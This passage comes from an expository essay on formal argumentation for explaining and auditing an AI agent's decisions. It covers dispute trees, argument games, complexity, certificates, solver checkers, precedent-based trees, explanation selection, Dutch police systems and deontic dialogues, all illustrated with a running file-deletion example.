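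Suppose one of the company's rules is that if a count finds an invoice missing, then the invoices are not all in the archive. The opponent could use this rule to begin an attack on C. The attack would need a count that found an invoice missing, and the agent's record contains none, so the branch would end there. An ordinary dispute tree would omit the attempt because it never became a complete argument, but a concrete tree would keep it. A reviewer could then see that the defence succeeded only because the record held no result from a count.

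Dung and colleagues say the proponent wastes time by answering objections that the opponent can never complete. That is reasonable for a program that only has to find an answer, but a reviewer may learn more from an abandoned objection than from a completed one. As with the critical questions in the previous section, an objection about missing invoices can be raised only if somebody anticipated it.

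### Argument games and their rules on repetition

Researchers also describe acceptance as a game in which the two players take turns. *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) presents games of this kind, and Caminada restates the one for grounded semantics. The proponent starts by naming the argument under discussion, and each later move must attack the one before it. The proponent may not repeat an argument. A player who cannot move loses.

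A single win proves little in this game, because the opponent may have chosen a weak attack. Suppose a court order to preserve the file also attacked A. The proponent would still win the sequence A, B, C, but would have lost if the opponent had played the court order. To show that the grounded rule accepts A, the proponent needs a winning reply to every possible objection. Writing out all those replies produces a finite dispute tree. A log of one successful exchange is therefore weaker evidence than a tree.

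Caminada's game for preferred semantics restricts the opponent instead of the proponent. The proponent may repeat an argument, since one reply can answer several objections, but the opponent may not raise the same objection twice. The opponent may object to any of the proponent's earlier moves, and wins if both players use the same argument. A single win for the proponent shows that some preferred set contains the disputed argument, because the proponent wins only when the opponent has no objections left.

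In Caminada's terms, the rules of the preferred game test whether somebody can reasonably accept the argument, while those of the grounded game test whether everybody has to. Caminada compares the preferred game to Socratic questioning, in which the questioner tries to lead the other person into a contradiction. The grounded game is closer to persuasion, where the proponent has the burden of proof.

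### Two valid trees for opposite decisions

The difference matters most in the deadlock described earlier, where A and B attack each other and nothing else bears on the case. In the tree for deletion, the proponent opens with A, the opponent objects with B, and the proponent can only reply with A again, so the branch never ends. The tree is admissible because the proponent uses only A and the opponent uses only B. If the players swap arguments, they produce a tree for keeping the file, which is also admissible. Dung and colleagues give a two-rule example with the same structure.

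| Test | Delete the file (A) | Keep the file (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an admissible tree? | Yes, infinite | Yes, infinite |
| Is there a finite tree? | No | No |
| Preferred game | Proponent wins with A, B, A | Proponent wins with B, A, B |
| Grounded game | Proponent loses after A, B | Proponent loses after B, A |

Either admissible tree shows that its decision has a consistent defence, but not whether the opposite decision has one too. A finite tree also shows that the opposite decision has none. If B attacks A, then B appears in the finite tree for A as an objection that the proponent has defeated, and no admissible set can contain B.

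A log can't store an infinite branch, so software has to cut it off at the first repetition. The saved branch A, B, A then has three nodes, as does the branch A, B, C in the original case. A reviewer could easily mistake a deadlock for a completed defence unless the display marks the last node as a repetition.

An infinite tree does not prove a deadlock, because the same decision in the same graph may also have a finite tree. If C is available and nothing attacks it, the proponent can answer B with either C, which gives a finite tree, or A, which gives an infinite one. A program that stops at the first admissible tree it finds may therefore record weaker support than the decision has. To check whether the support is stronger than recorded, the reviewer has to recompute the grounded labels or have a program search for a finite tree.

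Caminada also describes a stricter test based on *ideal semantics*, which accepts an argument if it belongs to an admissible set that no other admissible set attacks. The proponent must first win the preferred game. The players then start a new game for each argument the proponent rejected and try to defend it. In the deadlock, the proponent wins the first game for A, but a player can then defend B, so A fails. A company that lets its agents use the bolder rule could require a second search like this to check whether the opposite decision also has a defence.

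### How hard it is to check a claim

A program can test whether a set of arguments is admissible by going through the graph's attacks twice. On the first pass, it marks every argument that a member of the set attacks, and the test fails if any member is marked. On the second pass, it checks that every argument attacking a member is marked. The work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Grounded acceptance is also easy to test, since the program can run the labelling procedure again.

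Other claims are harder. The table uses the standard classes of complexity theory, which describe how difficulty grows in the worst case.

| Claim | What a checker has to do | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| This set is admissible | Go through the attacks twice | Easy (polynomial time) |
| The grounded rule accepts A | Compute the labels | Easy (polynomial time) |
| Some admissible set contains A | Find such a set, unless the record supplies it | NP-complete |
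| No admissible set contains B | Rule out every candidate | coNP-complete |
| Every preferred set contains A | Rule out every preferred set without A | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, but a proposed solution is easy to check. This suits an audit record because the agent does the difficult search and saves the admissible set, which the reviewer's program can confirm almost immediately.

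The last row of the table describes *sceptical* acceptance under preferred semantics, which a company might want if it used the bolder rule but let an agent act only when all the alternatives agreed. Saving one preferred set does not help, because the claim is about all of them, and there may be a great many. If a graph contains 20 separate pairs of equally ranked policies in conflict, either policy in each pair can prevail, which gives 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 preferred sets. Even a proposed counterexample is hard to confirm, because the checker has to show that no larger admissible set contains it. Complexity theorists do not expect a "yes" answer to have a short proof in general.

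These are worst cases, and a program may handle a graph of a few dozen arguments without trouble. They are still a reason for a company to prefer the grounded rule for decisions it expects other people to check.

### Trees that outgrow their graphs

A tree can take a lot of work to check even if the underlying question is easy. An argument that appears once in the graph may appear in many places in the tree, each time with the whole defence below it. Caminada gives a family of graphs in which this repetition makes the tree grow exponentially.

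A slightly simplified version has one argument at the top and layers of two arguments below it. Both arguments in the first layer attack the top one, and both arguments in each later layer attack both in the layer above. If the number of layers is even, the bottom arguments belong to the proponent and nothing attacks them. Every proponent node above them has two objections to answer, so the number of branches doubles every two layers.

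| Layers below the top | Arguments in the graph | Branches in the tree | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 21 | 32 | 125 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,024 | 4,093 |
| 40 | 81 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,301 |

Company policies seldom contain exceptions to exceptions twenty levels deep. The baseball case in ABDA-NL had 77 arguments but only 24 attacks, enough for this pattern to reach only six layers and eight branches. Repetition can still cause problems in a small tree. If three objections all fail because the invoices are in the archive, C appears three times, and a reviewer may check it three times or, worse, mistake the repeats for independent support.

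One way to avoid the repetition is to let the players remember what they have settled. Caminada's *grounded discussion game* does this with four kinds of move. The proponent claims that an argument has to be the case, and the opponent suggests an attacker that might be. The opponent later concedes an argument once all its attackers have failed, and retracts an attacker once the proponent has established something that defeats it. The deletion case takes six moves:

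1. The proponent claims that A has to be the case.
2. The opponent suggests that B might be.
3. The proponent claims that C has to be the case.
4. The opponent concedes C, which has no attackers.
5. The opponent retracts B.
6. The opponent concedes A.

If the proponent plays well, each argument takes two moves, one to raise it and one to settle it. In the 20-layer graph, the proponent can use just 11 arguments against the opponent's 20, so the discussion takes 62 moves, while the tree needs 4,093 nodes.

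### Labels as a shorter certificate

A list of labels can be even shorter. A checker only has to confirm that each "in" or "out" label fits the labels of the argument's attackers, under the same rules. For the 20-layer graph, 31 labels are enough. Computer scientists call such a list a *certificate*, extra output that makes an answer easy to verify.

The labels alone prove only that the "in" arguments form an admissible set. In the deadlock, both "A in, B out" and "B in, A out" pass the test. To prove grounded acceptance, the list also needs what Caminada calls a *min-max numbering*. An "in" argument without attackers gets the number 1. Any other "in" argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, and an "out" argument gets one more than the lowest number among its "in" attackers.

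In the deletion case, C gets 1, B gets 2 and A gets 3. In the deadlock, A's number would have to be one more than B's, and B's one more than A's. No finite numbers satisfy this, so the definition assigns both arguments infinity. If every number on the list is finite, the grounded rule accepts all the "in" arguments. The numbers count the steps back to an argument that nobody disputes, so checking them catches a circular defence that checking the labels alone would miss.

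A valid certificate, like any calculation on the graph, cannot show that D is missing, that a rule misstates a policy or that the agent decided in some other way. The certificate is also a poor explanation. Caminada imagines a doctor who asks a system why it recommends a treatment and receives an answer about the minimal fixpoint of a function. The answer would be correct but useless to the doctor. Čyras and colleagues argue more generally that a system is not explainable merely because it uses symbols and logic.

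Companies may therefore want to keep a numbered list for the checking program and give reviewers a tree or something shorter. Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, show that one record can provide both a short explanation and a detailed one. In their example, a financial adviser recommends bonds. A client may be satisfied to hear that bonds meet the goals of stability and low risk, while someone who wants to understand the method can read the dispute in which an opponent questions each goal. They prove that a program can extract the short explanation from the detailed one, which keeps the two consistent.

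### Independent checkers for solver output

For the harder claims in the earlier table, a company would probably use a solver, a general-purpose program for large logical problems. Argument graphs are easy to translate into logic programs for *answer-set* solvers, which look for consistent sets of conclusions. Solvers use complicated shortcuts that can have bugs. If a solver reports that an admissible set contains A, it can display the set for anyone to check, but it has nothing comparable to display when it reports that no admissible set contains B. A reviewer needs that second kind of report to know that the agent had no defensible alternative.

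A solver can support a negative answer with a proof that a much simpler program checks. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build such checkers and modify the answer-set solver clingo to produce the proofs. Each proof went to two checkers written by separate agents and verified with different tools. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the 15,693 runs with supported settings, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. The project also found errors in five solvers. One of them, clasp, is the engine inside clingo, and in some cases it wrongly reported that a problem had no solution. Philipp studied general-purpose solvers, not argumentation software in particular, but an argumentation program that relies on clasp would inherit its errors.

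The checkers had weaknesses too. In one experiment, Philipp swapped two commands in the step where a checker outputs its result. The altered program still passed formal verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp closed this gap by verifying the output step as well, and publishes a list of everything users still have to trust, including the specifications, the programs that read input files, and the *grounding* step, which is unrelated to grounded semantics.

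Grounding turns a general rule into statements about particular cases, so a rule that covers any file with a recent invoice becomes one statement for each customer's file. If a faulty program omitted one customer's statement, the solver would correctly solve the wrong problem and its proof would still pass. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) address this with a program that logs every step of grounding and an independent checker that confirms the result is equivalent to the original rules. Checking takes at most a small multiple of the grounding time. The prototype accepts only rules in a restricted form, and Van Caudenberg and colleagues note that clingo does not yet produce certificates for its own grounding.

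With both kinds of proof, a reviewer could trace an answer back to the formal rules without trusting the solver or the translation software. People would still have to check that those rules match the policies, as with the mistranslated clauses in the previous section. A company that uses the grounded rule on small graphs can use a much simpler check. It can compare the labels computed by two short programs written by different people, which would catch most of the errors that the proofs are meant to exclude.

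### Trees for decisions based on past cases

Some organisations decide by precedent, and dispute trees can represent that as well. Paulino-Passos and Toni examine one method for this in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*. Each past case is an argument for its own outcome, and a default case represents the outcome when there are no special features. A past case attacks a less specific case with the opposite outcome, unless another case with the attacker's outcome lies between them in specificity. The new case attacks every past case that is irrelevant to it.

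An *arbitrated dispute tree* explains the result. Its nodes are labeled "winning" or "losing" instead of with the players' names. Every attacker of a winning node appears below it as a losing node, and every losing node has one winning attacker below it. The default case is always at the root and may win or lose, so the tree can explain either a standard outcome or an exception.

Paulino-Passos and Toni use credit applications as an example. By default, the system refuses an applicant aged 30 with an income of £25,000. A past applicant aged 40 with £30,000 received credit, one aged 60 with £42,000 did not, and one aged 86 with £150,000 did. Cases further from the default in both age and income count as more specific. For a new applicant aged 90, the tree runs through the default and the three past cases in order, and the precedent of the 86-year-old defeats the refusal of the 60-year-old.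 For an applicant aged 50 with £50,000, the first three nodes are the same, but the new case then defeats the refusal of the 60-year-old because that precedent is irrelevant to a younger applicant.

A tree for one person can be used to predict the outcome for another. Paulino-Passos and Toni's method cannot always adapt a tree to a new case, but they prove that when it can, the result is a correct tree for that case. A reviewer who has checked one tree could use it to test whether the system treats similar requests alike.

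Now suppose the company in the deletion case keeps its past decisions in this form. By default it deletes a former customer's file. It once kept a file because of recent invoices, and it later deleted one whose recent invoices were already in the archive. On a third occasion it kept a file because one of the archived invoices was missing. For the new request, the agent records recent invoices and an archive, but nothing missing:

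```
Winning    Default: delete
  Losing     Past case: recent invoices; keep
    Winning    Past case: recent invoices, in the archive; delete
      Losing     Past case: in the archive, but one missing; keep
        Winning    The new request, which has no missing invoice on record
```

The decision is still wrong, but the tree now contains the consideration the agent overlooked. The precedent about the missing invoice is defeated only because the new request lacks that feature, so a reviewer who reaches the last line has an obvious reason to ask whether anyone counted. This protection depends on the company having met the problem before and recorded it as a feature of the case.

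If two past cases have identical features and opposite outcomes, they attack each other, which brings back the deadlock and may make the tree infinite. Paulino-Passos and Toni do not accept infinite trees as explanations, but their system still produces a decision. It returns the default outcome if the grounded rule accepts the default case, and the opposite outcome otherwise. Suppose the company has deleted one file with recent invoices and kept another exactly like it, and a third such file comes up. The system keeps the third file if the default is to delete, and deletes it if the default is to keep.

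## Choosing which arguments to show

A dispute tree shows only one reply to an objection, even if the proponent has two good ones. Larger graphs need to leave out more. In ABDA-NL's baseball case, the 24 attacks can involve at most 48 of the 77 arguments, so at least 29 take no part in any conflict. A reader who asks why one side won may not need to see them.

Two additions to the deletion case are enough to compare the main methods of selection. Argument E is a second answer to B: the company's accountant holds copies of the invoices, which the records policy also accepts. Argument F is for stopping the newsletter, because the customer has unsubscribed. The agent still hasn't found D, so its record looks like this:

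```
C  In the finance archive ───────┐
                                 ├──> B  Keep ──> A  Delete
E  Copies with the accountant ───┘

F  Stop the newsletter
```

Grounded and preferred semantics agree on this graph. They accept A, C, E and F and reject B.

### Defenders and unanswered attackers

Answering the question "why delete the file?" by saying that A belongs to the accepted set {A, C, E, F} is correct but gives no reason, and F is irrelevant to the question. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, therefore build explanations only from relevant arguments. An argument is *relevant* to A if it does not attack itself and a chain of attacks leads from it to A. It attacks A, directly or indirectly, if the chain has an odd number of attacks, and defends A if the number is even. B is one attack away from A, so it attacks A, while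 C and E are two away, so they defend it. F is excluded because no chain leads from it to A.

An *acceptance explanation* consists of the defenders in the accepted set, which for A are {C, E}. A *non-acceptance explanation* consists of the attackers that the accepted set leaves unanswered. For B these are also {C, E}, because the arguments that defend deletion also defeat retention. Preferred semantics may give several accepted sets. A program then explains why every set contains an argument by listing its defenders in each set, but needs only one list to explain why at least one set contains it. Once the program has the accepted sets, it can extract these lists in polynomial time by following the arrows backwards.

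An argument that nothing attacks has an empty acceptance explanation, and Borg and Bex prove that every other accepted argument has a non-empty one. They suggest that when the explanation is empty, an application could tell the user that there are no conflicts. An officer who asked why the agent accepted C would get this answer. It is true of the graph, but it reassures the officer even though D is missing from the graph.

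Removing E from the graph and adding D shows why a program might reject deletion. The non-acceptance explanation for A is then {B, D}, because B attacks A directly and D attacks it indirectly by defeating C. Borg and Bex also offer a shorter version that lists only direct attackers, in this case {B}. The customer may only want to know that the company is keeping their file because it holds recent invoices, but the company's auditor would also want to know about the invoice that never reached the archive.

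### Necessary, sufficient and minimal explanations

Even a list of relevant arguments can be long. Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, shorten it with two ideas from philosophy and cognitive science:

- A set of arguments is *sufficient* for accepting A if its members are relevant to A, do not attack one another and defend A against all its attackers.
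- An argument is *necessary* for accepting A if it is relevant to A and no admissible set contains A without it.

In the extended record, {C}, {E} and {C, E} are all sufficient for accepting A. Neither C nor E is necessary, because A can be accepted with either one alone. In the original three-argument record, C was both sufficient and necessary.

A set of arguments is sufficient for a rejection if it contains a direct attacker of the rejected argument. A set with an indirect attacker is also sufficient if no other argument interferes with the attack, or if the set counters those that do. An argument is necessary for a rejection if removing it from the graph would make the rejected argument acceptable. In the version with D but not E, B and D are both necessary for rejecting A, because removing either would let the deletion go ahead.

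A list of necessary arguments is useful to an auditor because the decision depends on every item in it. Even when the list is empty, the decision may still depend on a single premise. Borg and Bex point out in the 2024 paper that a premise shared by two arguments can be necessary even though neither argument is. If a single export job sent the invoices to both the archive and the accountant, C and E both depend on that job having sent everything, so one failed export could defeat them both. A program would find this connection only if it looked for necessary premises instead of treating each argument as a unit.

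*Minimal* can mean having the fewest members or having no unnecessary members. {C} and {E} are minimal sufficient sets in both senses, so the program must still choose between them. Minimality without sufficiency doesn't help here because the graph has only one preferred set and therefore only one full list of defenders, {C, E}, which is trivially the smallest.

In *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, Fan and Toni (2015) had earlier combined relevance and admissibility in a single definition. A set is *related admissible* if it is admissible and contains a topic that all its members defend, where every argument counts as defending itself. For the topic A, the related admissible sets are {A, C}, {A, E} and {A, C, E}. The set {A, C, F} is admissible but not related admissible for A, because F does not defend A.

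Fan and Toni call the two kinds of brief explanation *minimal* and *compact*. In their example, someone chooses a student residence over two hotels, one noisy and expensive, the other expensive and fully booked. "Neither hotel is cheap" is the minimal explanation because it deals with both hotels in one argument. "The first is noisy and the second is full" uses two arguments, but it is compact because neither can be removed. A *verbose* explanation includes every compatible reason.

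They also prove that the proponent's arguments in any admissible dispute tree form an explanation of this kind. The extended record has two such trees. The proponent answers B with C in one and with E in the other. A program must combine the two trees to get the verbose explanation {A, C, E}.

### Contrastive explanations

People who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?". Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call P the fact and Q the foil, and require that no accepted set contain both. The contrastive explanation consists of the arguments that help explain both why the program accepted the fact and why it rejected the foil. If there are none, the program gives the two explanations side by side. If the user names no foil, the program can use all the fact's direct attackers as foils.

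The question "why delete rather than keep?" therefore has the answer {C, E}. The contrast removes nothing here because A faced only one objection.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer in the extended record |
|---|---|---|
| Why delete? | All accepted defenders | C and E |
| Why delete? | Minimal sufficient set | C alone, or E alone |
| Why delete? | Necessary arguments | None |
| Why delete? | Minimal related admissible set | A and C, or A and E |
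| Why delete? | Verbose related admissible set | A, C and E |
| Why not keep? | Unanswered attackers | C and E |
| Why delete rather than keep? | Contrastive | C and E |

### Which arguments people choose

These definitions draw on research into how people explain things, but people might still choose different arguments. *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, presented at the 2024 COMMA conference on computational argumentation, tested this by showing participants an argument graph and having them select arguments from it to explain another argument. The study compared their selections with related admissibility and a variant called directly related admissibility, and found both cognitively plausible.

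In an associated master's thesis, *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers (2023) collected explanations from 127 participants, who favoured small sets of direct defenders. Scheffers notes that the difficulty of the task may have affected the result. The thesis covers only accepted arguments and leaves the effect of a person's goals to later work. Goals matter for auditing because the participants were explaining a conclusion, and people looking for a mistake might choose different arguments.

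In the deletion record, every defender of A is direct, so this preference has little downside. The downside is much larger in the 20-layer graph from the previous section, where the top argument has 20 attackers and 20 defenders. A minimal sufficient set contains 10 of the defenders, but only two of the 20 are direct. Those two do not form an admissible set, because the arguments in the layer below attack them. A reader who sees only those two has to trust that the program answered the remaining attacks.

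In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), participants classified items using explanations derived from a logic program. Removing irrelevant details significantly reduced their cognitive effort, while grouping details significantly improved their understanding. Grouping C and E under "other copies of the invoices exist" may therefore be better for an audit than dropping one of them.

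### Argumentation systems at the Dutch police

The Dutch National Police use argumentation in practice. One of their systems helps people report online trade fraud, and it has been in use since September 2019, according to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, the Dutch government's entry on the tool in the Algorithm Register. The police and the Ministry of Justice also funded *A Basic Framework for Explanations in Argumentation* (2021), an earlier version of Borg and Bex's framework.

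*Argumentation-driven Information Extraction* (Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic design. The system extracts observations from the complainant's text, builds arguments from them and may ask further questions. Bex (2023) illustrates this with an invented report about a bicycle sale. The seller claimed to live far away and promised to send the bicycle. The buyer paid and received nothing, then learned from Facebook that the seller lived nearby. The false location is evidence of deception, and the deception, payment and missing delivery together support a presumption of fraud. The rules and their exceptions come from criminal law and police policy.

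The program also checks whether new information could still change the conclusion, and if so, which information. This lets it explain which legal rules led it to ask a question and why it did not need to ask another. The complainant can ignore its advice, and the police process every report regardless.

A second system is for police analysts who investigate suspicious web shops. Odekerken and Bex, in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, describe its design:

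1. A program downloads the shop's pages and extracts features, such as a quality-mark logo, sometimes consulting outside databases.
2. An ASPIC+ program applies rules to the features and computes the grounded set. If the page shows the logo but the organisation behind it has no record of the shop, the program derives the factor "uses fake hallmark logo".
3. The system compares the shop's factors with past cases. It labels the shop fraudulent if its factors are at least as bad as those of a past fraudulent shop, and legitimate if they are at least as good as those of a past legitimate one. Otherwise it leaves the shop undecided.
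4. An analyst reviews the advice and can correct a feature or add a factor.

The analyst first sees the factors and a comparable past case, and can ask for the underlying arguments. The explanation also lists information that would change the advice. In one example, a shop seems legitimate because its company registration and tax number check out, but a foreign bank account would change the advice, and the analyst can check for one by making a payment. Odekerken and Bex include these suggestions partly because they worry that analysts will rely too much on the system and miss its mistakes.

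Borg and Bex (2021), in *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, apply their framework to the police's applications, whose users include analysts and members of the public. Their work on contrastive explanations uses an altered version of the web-shop system because the real one cannot be published. In it, a complaint normally leads to an investigation, and an investigation that finds a suspicious web address normally leads to a finding of fraud. There are two possible exceptions. The complainant may have retracted the complaint, but the retraction doesn't count if the police know the owner. The shop may also be registered with the chamber of commerce, but the registration doesn't count if it was recently withdrawn.

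The acceptance explanation for the finding of fraud contains the answers to both exceptions. If the analyst asks why the program found fraud rather than accepting the first exception, the contrastive explanation contains only the answer to that exception.

However, neither explanation shows how weak the finding of fraud is. Only one of the graph's four preferred sets contains it. Grounded semantics doesn't accept it, because each exception and its answer attack each other. An analyst who reads the two answers without knowing which semantics produced them could easily mistake a permissible conclusion for an established one. The design Odekerken and Bex describe avoids this problem by using grounded semantics.

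### What an auditor needs besides the reasons

None of the answers in the table for the deletion case includes B. Each consists of the decision, the arguments defending it, or both, so someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn that the records policy called for keeping the file. A US financial auditor who left out such contradictory information would breach the documentation standard described in the first section.

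The omission is more serious when the agent has found an objection and rejected it. Suppose the agent found D but answered it with a new argument G, because the missing invoice turned up under another customer's number in a second count. The full list of defenders would then be {C, E, G}, the direct defenders would still be {C, E}, and D would appear in neither list. An auditor would probably want to check the second count first, but couldn't tell from the shorter list that it had taken place.

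Alternative defences also matter. If the program shows only C, an auditor who finds an invoice missing from the archive may conclude that the deletion was wrong, although E could still justify it. If the program shows only E, the auditor has no reason to look in the archive, and the fault there may affect the next customer. Both answers are minimal and sufficient, so a company could choose whichever looks better and still satisfy the definitions. The same problem arises with rejected arguments. C is sufficient for rejecting B, but an auditor needs to know B's other attackers to judge whether B would be accepted if C failed.

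Even removing irrelevant arguments is risky. If different wording has hidden a conflict, as with the "customer record" and the "client file" earlier, an argument for keeping the file may have no arrows. The program then removes it along with the newsletter argument, although a careful reader of the full graph could have noticed it.

### Keeping the full graph and generating extracts

The company can store the whole graph and generate a different extract for each reader. The customer could receive one direct reason, while the auditor could request all the defenders, the rejected objections and the unconnected arguments. Generating an extract takes little computation. Keeping the whole graph also means nobody has to decide in advance what a later investigation will need, which is a good reason never to store an extract in its place.

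The auditor must still decide what to request. A satisfying first answer may discourage further questions, and satisfaction is a poor guide to quality. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that explanations of any form increased citizens' trust. A company could include everything relevant to the decision, on both sides, in the default extract for auditors. That would be a manageable four arguments for the deletion record, but for the 20-layer graph it would be all 41, which is the full graph that was too large to read.

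Some questions also have no answer in the graph. The most useful one in the deletion case may be "why delete the whole file rather than everything except the invoices?" The agent never considered partial deletion, so the record has no argument for it to use as the foil.

The web-shop design also suggests checks that nobody has made yet. Its rules let an analyst's observation override a feature that the software extracted. If the company treated "the invoices are in the archive" the same way, the program could show the officer that the original three-argument decision would change if a person looked and found an invoice missing. Nobody would have to anticipate D specifically. Odekerken and Bex propose the design but don't test whether such prompts make analysts more careful, and the prompts cover only features in the rules. For anything else, such as a kind of court order that nobody has coded,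 the analyst has to notice the gap and add a new factor.

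## Dialogues that explain why one duty prevailed

Someone who reads an extract from a graph cannot respond to it. In a dialogue, the reader can object to a particular argument and see how the system answers. When two policies conflict, the natural opening question names both duties: why did the agent have to delete the file, despite the duty to keep it? Van Berkel and Straßer (2024), in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, give formal rules for answering questions of this kind. ("Deontic" means concerning duties and permissions.)

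The system works with facts, norms and constraints. A norm (φ, ψ) means that, given φ, ψ is obligatory. A constraint is a statement that every duty must be consistent with. Some arguments use facts and norms to establish a duty. Others show that a norm doesn't apply because its duty would clash with a constraint or with another norm's duty. These arguments attack every argument that uses the norm.

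The deletion case needs some adjustment to fit the system. There are no rankings, so A and B attack each other as if the two policies were equal. There are also no rules that switch off other rules, so the archive exception has to become a constraint: because the invoices are in the archive, no duty may rule out deleting the file. This is cruder than the original exception, since it would also block a court order to preserve the file.

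### The dialogue move by move

1. The agent states the duty it acted on, which is to delete the file.
2. The officer asks why it had to delete the file despite the duty to keep it.
3. The agent gives argument A: the customer asked for deletion, and the privacy norm requires deletion on request.
4. The agent asks the officer to support the supposed duty to keep the file.
5. The officer gives argument B: the file holds recent invoices, and the retention norm requires the company to keep such files.
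6. The officer shows that A and B are incompatible, since nobody can both delete and keep the file.
7. The agent answers B with C: the duty to keep the file clashes with the constraint, so the retention norm doesn't apply.
8. The officer objects to A: the retention norm applies, so the privacy norm cannot.
9. The agent answers this with C as well.

The protocol fixes the first four moves. After that, the players may only give arguments, and an objection to an argument must show that at least one of its norms does not apply. Neither player may attack their own arguments or use the same argument twice against the same move. The agent may answer each objection only once. The rules on repetition are the same as in the grounded and preferred argument games described earlier. They apply within a single branch, so the agent can use C twice here.

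A successful dialogue meets four conditions:

| Condition | Who has the burden of proof | Deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed duty survives every objection | Agent | C answers every objection to A |
| The rival duty has an argument, which is incompatible with the claim | Officer | A and B cannot both stand |
| The agent defeats the rival duty and can defend the argument that does so | Agent | C defeats B, and nothing attacks C |
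| The agent's two defences are consistent with each other | Officer, who has to show any inconsistency | A and C are compatible |

The last condition prevents the agent from defending deletion with one norm and defeating the duty to keep with another that contradicts it.

If the agent defends its claim but the officer cannot show a conflict, the dialogue is only *semi-successful*. This would happen if the officer asked why the agent deleted the file despite the duty to stop the newsletter, because the agent can do both. The wording of the norms could also cause it. Suppose the retention norm said to keep files whose recent invoices are *not* in the archive. Then the officer could not construct B, and the agent would defend A without mentioning the archive. The decision would be the same, but the explanation would omit the premise that the officer most needs to check.

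Van Berkel and Straßer count a dialogue as proof only if it is *saturated*, meaning the players have made every available argument. A busy officer who asks one question and accepts the first answer has not tested the decision, especially as the officer has the burden of proof on two of the four conditions. A company could have a program play the officer's part until the dialogue is saturated, then let the human officer explore the branches that look doubtful.

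### What the dialogues prove

Van Berkel and Straßer illustrate the method with a well-known puzzle about what to do after breaking a rule. Billie ought to help her neighbours. If she goes, she must tell them she is coming, and if she doesn't go, she must not tell them. Billie doesn't go. A user can ask why she must not tell them, despite her apparent duty to do so. The system's answer is that the duty to tell depends on the norm about helping, which no longer applies once her duties have to be consistent with the fact that she isn't going. The reverse question, why she must tell them despite the duty not to, leads to an unsuccessful dialogue because the same argument defeats the claim that she must tell them.

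They also prove that the dialogues match the semantics. Under the preferred rules, the agent can defend an argument against every objection exactly when some preferred set contains the argument. Under the grounded rules, the agent can do so exactly when the grounded set contains the argument.

In this system, the grounded set contains exactly the arguments that all the preferred sets share, and a program finds it in two rounds. In the first round, it accepts arguments such as C that use only facts and constraints. In the second, it accepts the arguments that those defend, such as A. A duty therefore passes the cautious test only if facts and constraints alone can defeat every objection to it.

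This helps with a harder claim from the section on dispute trees, that every preferred set contains A. In general, such a claim has no short proof, but here it is enough to check whether A is in the grounded set. Each round may still take a lot of computation, because the arguments use classical logic. The result also covers only duties supported by the same argument in every preferred set. If different sets support a duty for different reasons, the grounded set may not include it.

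Without the archive, A and B would be deadlocked. As in the argument games, the agent could then successfully explain either decision under the preferred rules but neither under the grounded rules.

### Limits of the protocol

Suppose the officer has counted the invoices and knows that one is missing. The protocol gives the officer no way to say so, because an objection can target only norms, and C contains just facts and a constraint. The officer would have to correct the inputs and start a new dialogue.

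Even then the result would be wrong for this company. Without the constraint, A and B are deadlocked, although the company ranks the records policy higher. Van Berkel and Straßer leave priorities between norms to future work. They also want to add permissions, and note that a permission generally does not reinstate an obligation. So if the archive clause only *permits* the company to discard the file, a lawyer might accept that the agent was allowed to delete it but deny that C restores the duty to delete it.

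The protocol also doesn't adapt to the listener. It gives a lawyer and a new employee the same answers, whereas a good explainer would find out what each of them doesn't understand and address that. It further assumes that both players draw on the same facts and norms. Van Berkel and Straßer point out that in practice each side's knowledge may be incomplete, and the two may not overlap at all. An officer is most useful as a reviewer when they know something the agent doesn't, but the current model can't represent that knowledge.

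They name three further problems. An explanation should identify the kind of conflict, because an exception to a duty differs from a duty that arises after a violation. The system should detect when two duties don't really conflict and let the questioner withdraw the comparison. Duties derived from past cases need a different approach altogether.

### Explanations that survive new facts

A program can check whether any further fact would change the decision, without waiting for an objection. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues apply this test to norms in *Stable Normative Explanations* (2022). An explanation is stable if it still supports its conclusion no matter what facts are added, as long as all the facts are consistent.

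A later paper with the same main title, by Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), restates the definition for argument graphs. An explanation is stable if it still works for every consistent set of facts that contains the known facts. The rules and the ranking stay fixed, and each set may include only facts that the rules already mention as conditions.

*Argumentation and explanation in the law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2023) gives an example adapted from Australian commercial law. A private individual who engages in credit activities breaks the law, unless they have a licence. A ban from the regulator overrides the licence. The credit activity alone is not a stable explanation for finding a violation, because a licence would change the result. Adding the ban makes the explanation stable, because no further fact in the rules would excuse the person.

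The deletion case has the same alternating structure. To apply the test, suppose the company also has two rules about evidence. The first is that if a log shows a completed export, the invoices are normally in the archive. The second, which outranks the first, is that if a count shows an invoice is missing, the archive is incomplete. The archive exception becomes a rule for deletion that outranks the retention rule.

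| Known facts | Decision | Further fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for deletion | Delete | The file holds recent invoices |
| The same, and the file holds recent invoices | Keep | A log shows a completed export |
| The same, and a log shows a completed export | Delete | A count finds an invoice missing |
| The same, and a count finds an invoice missing | Keep | None in these rules |

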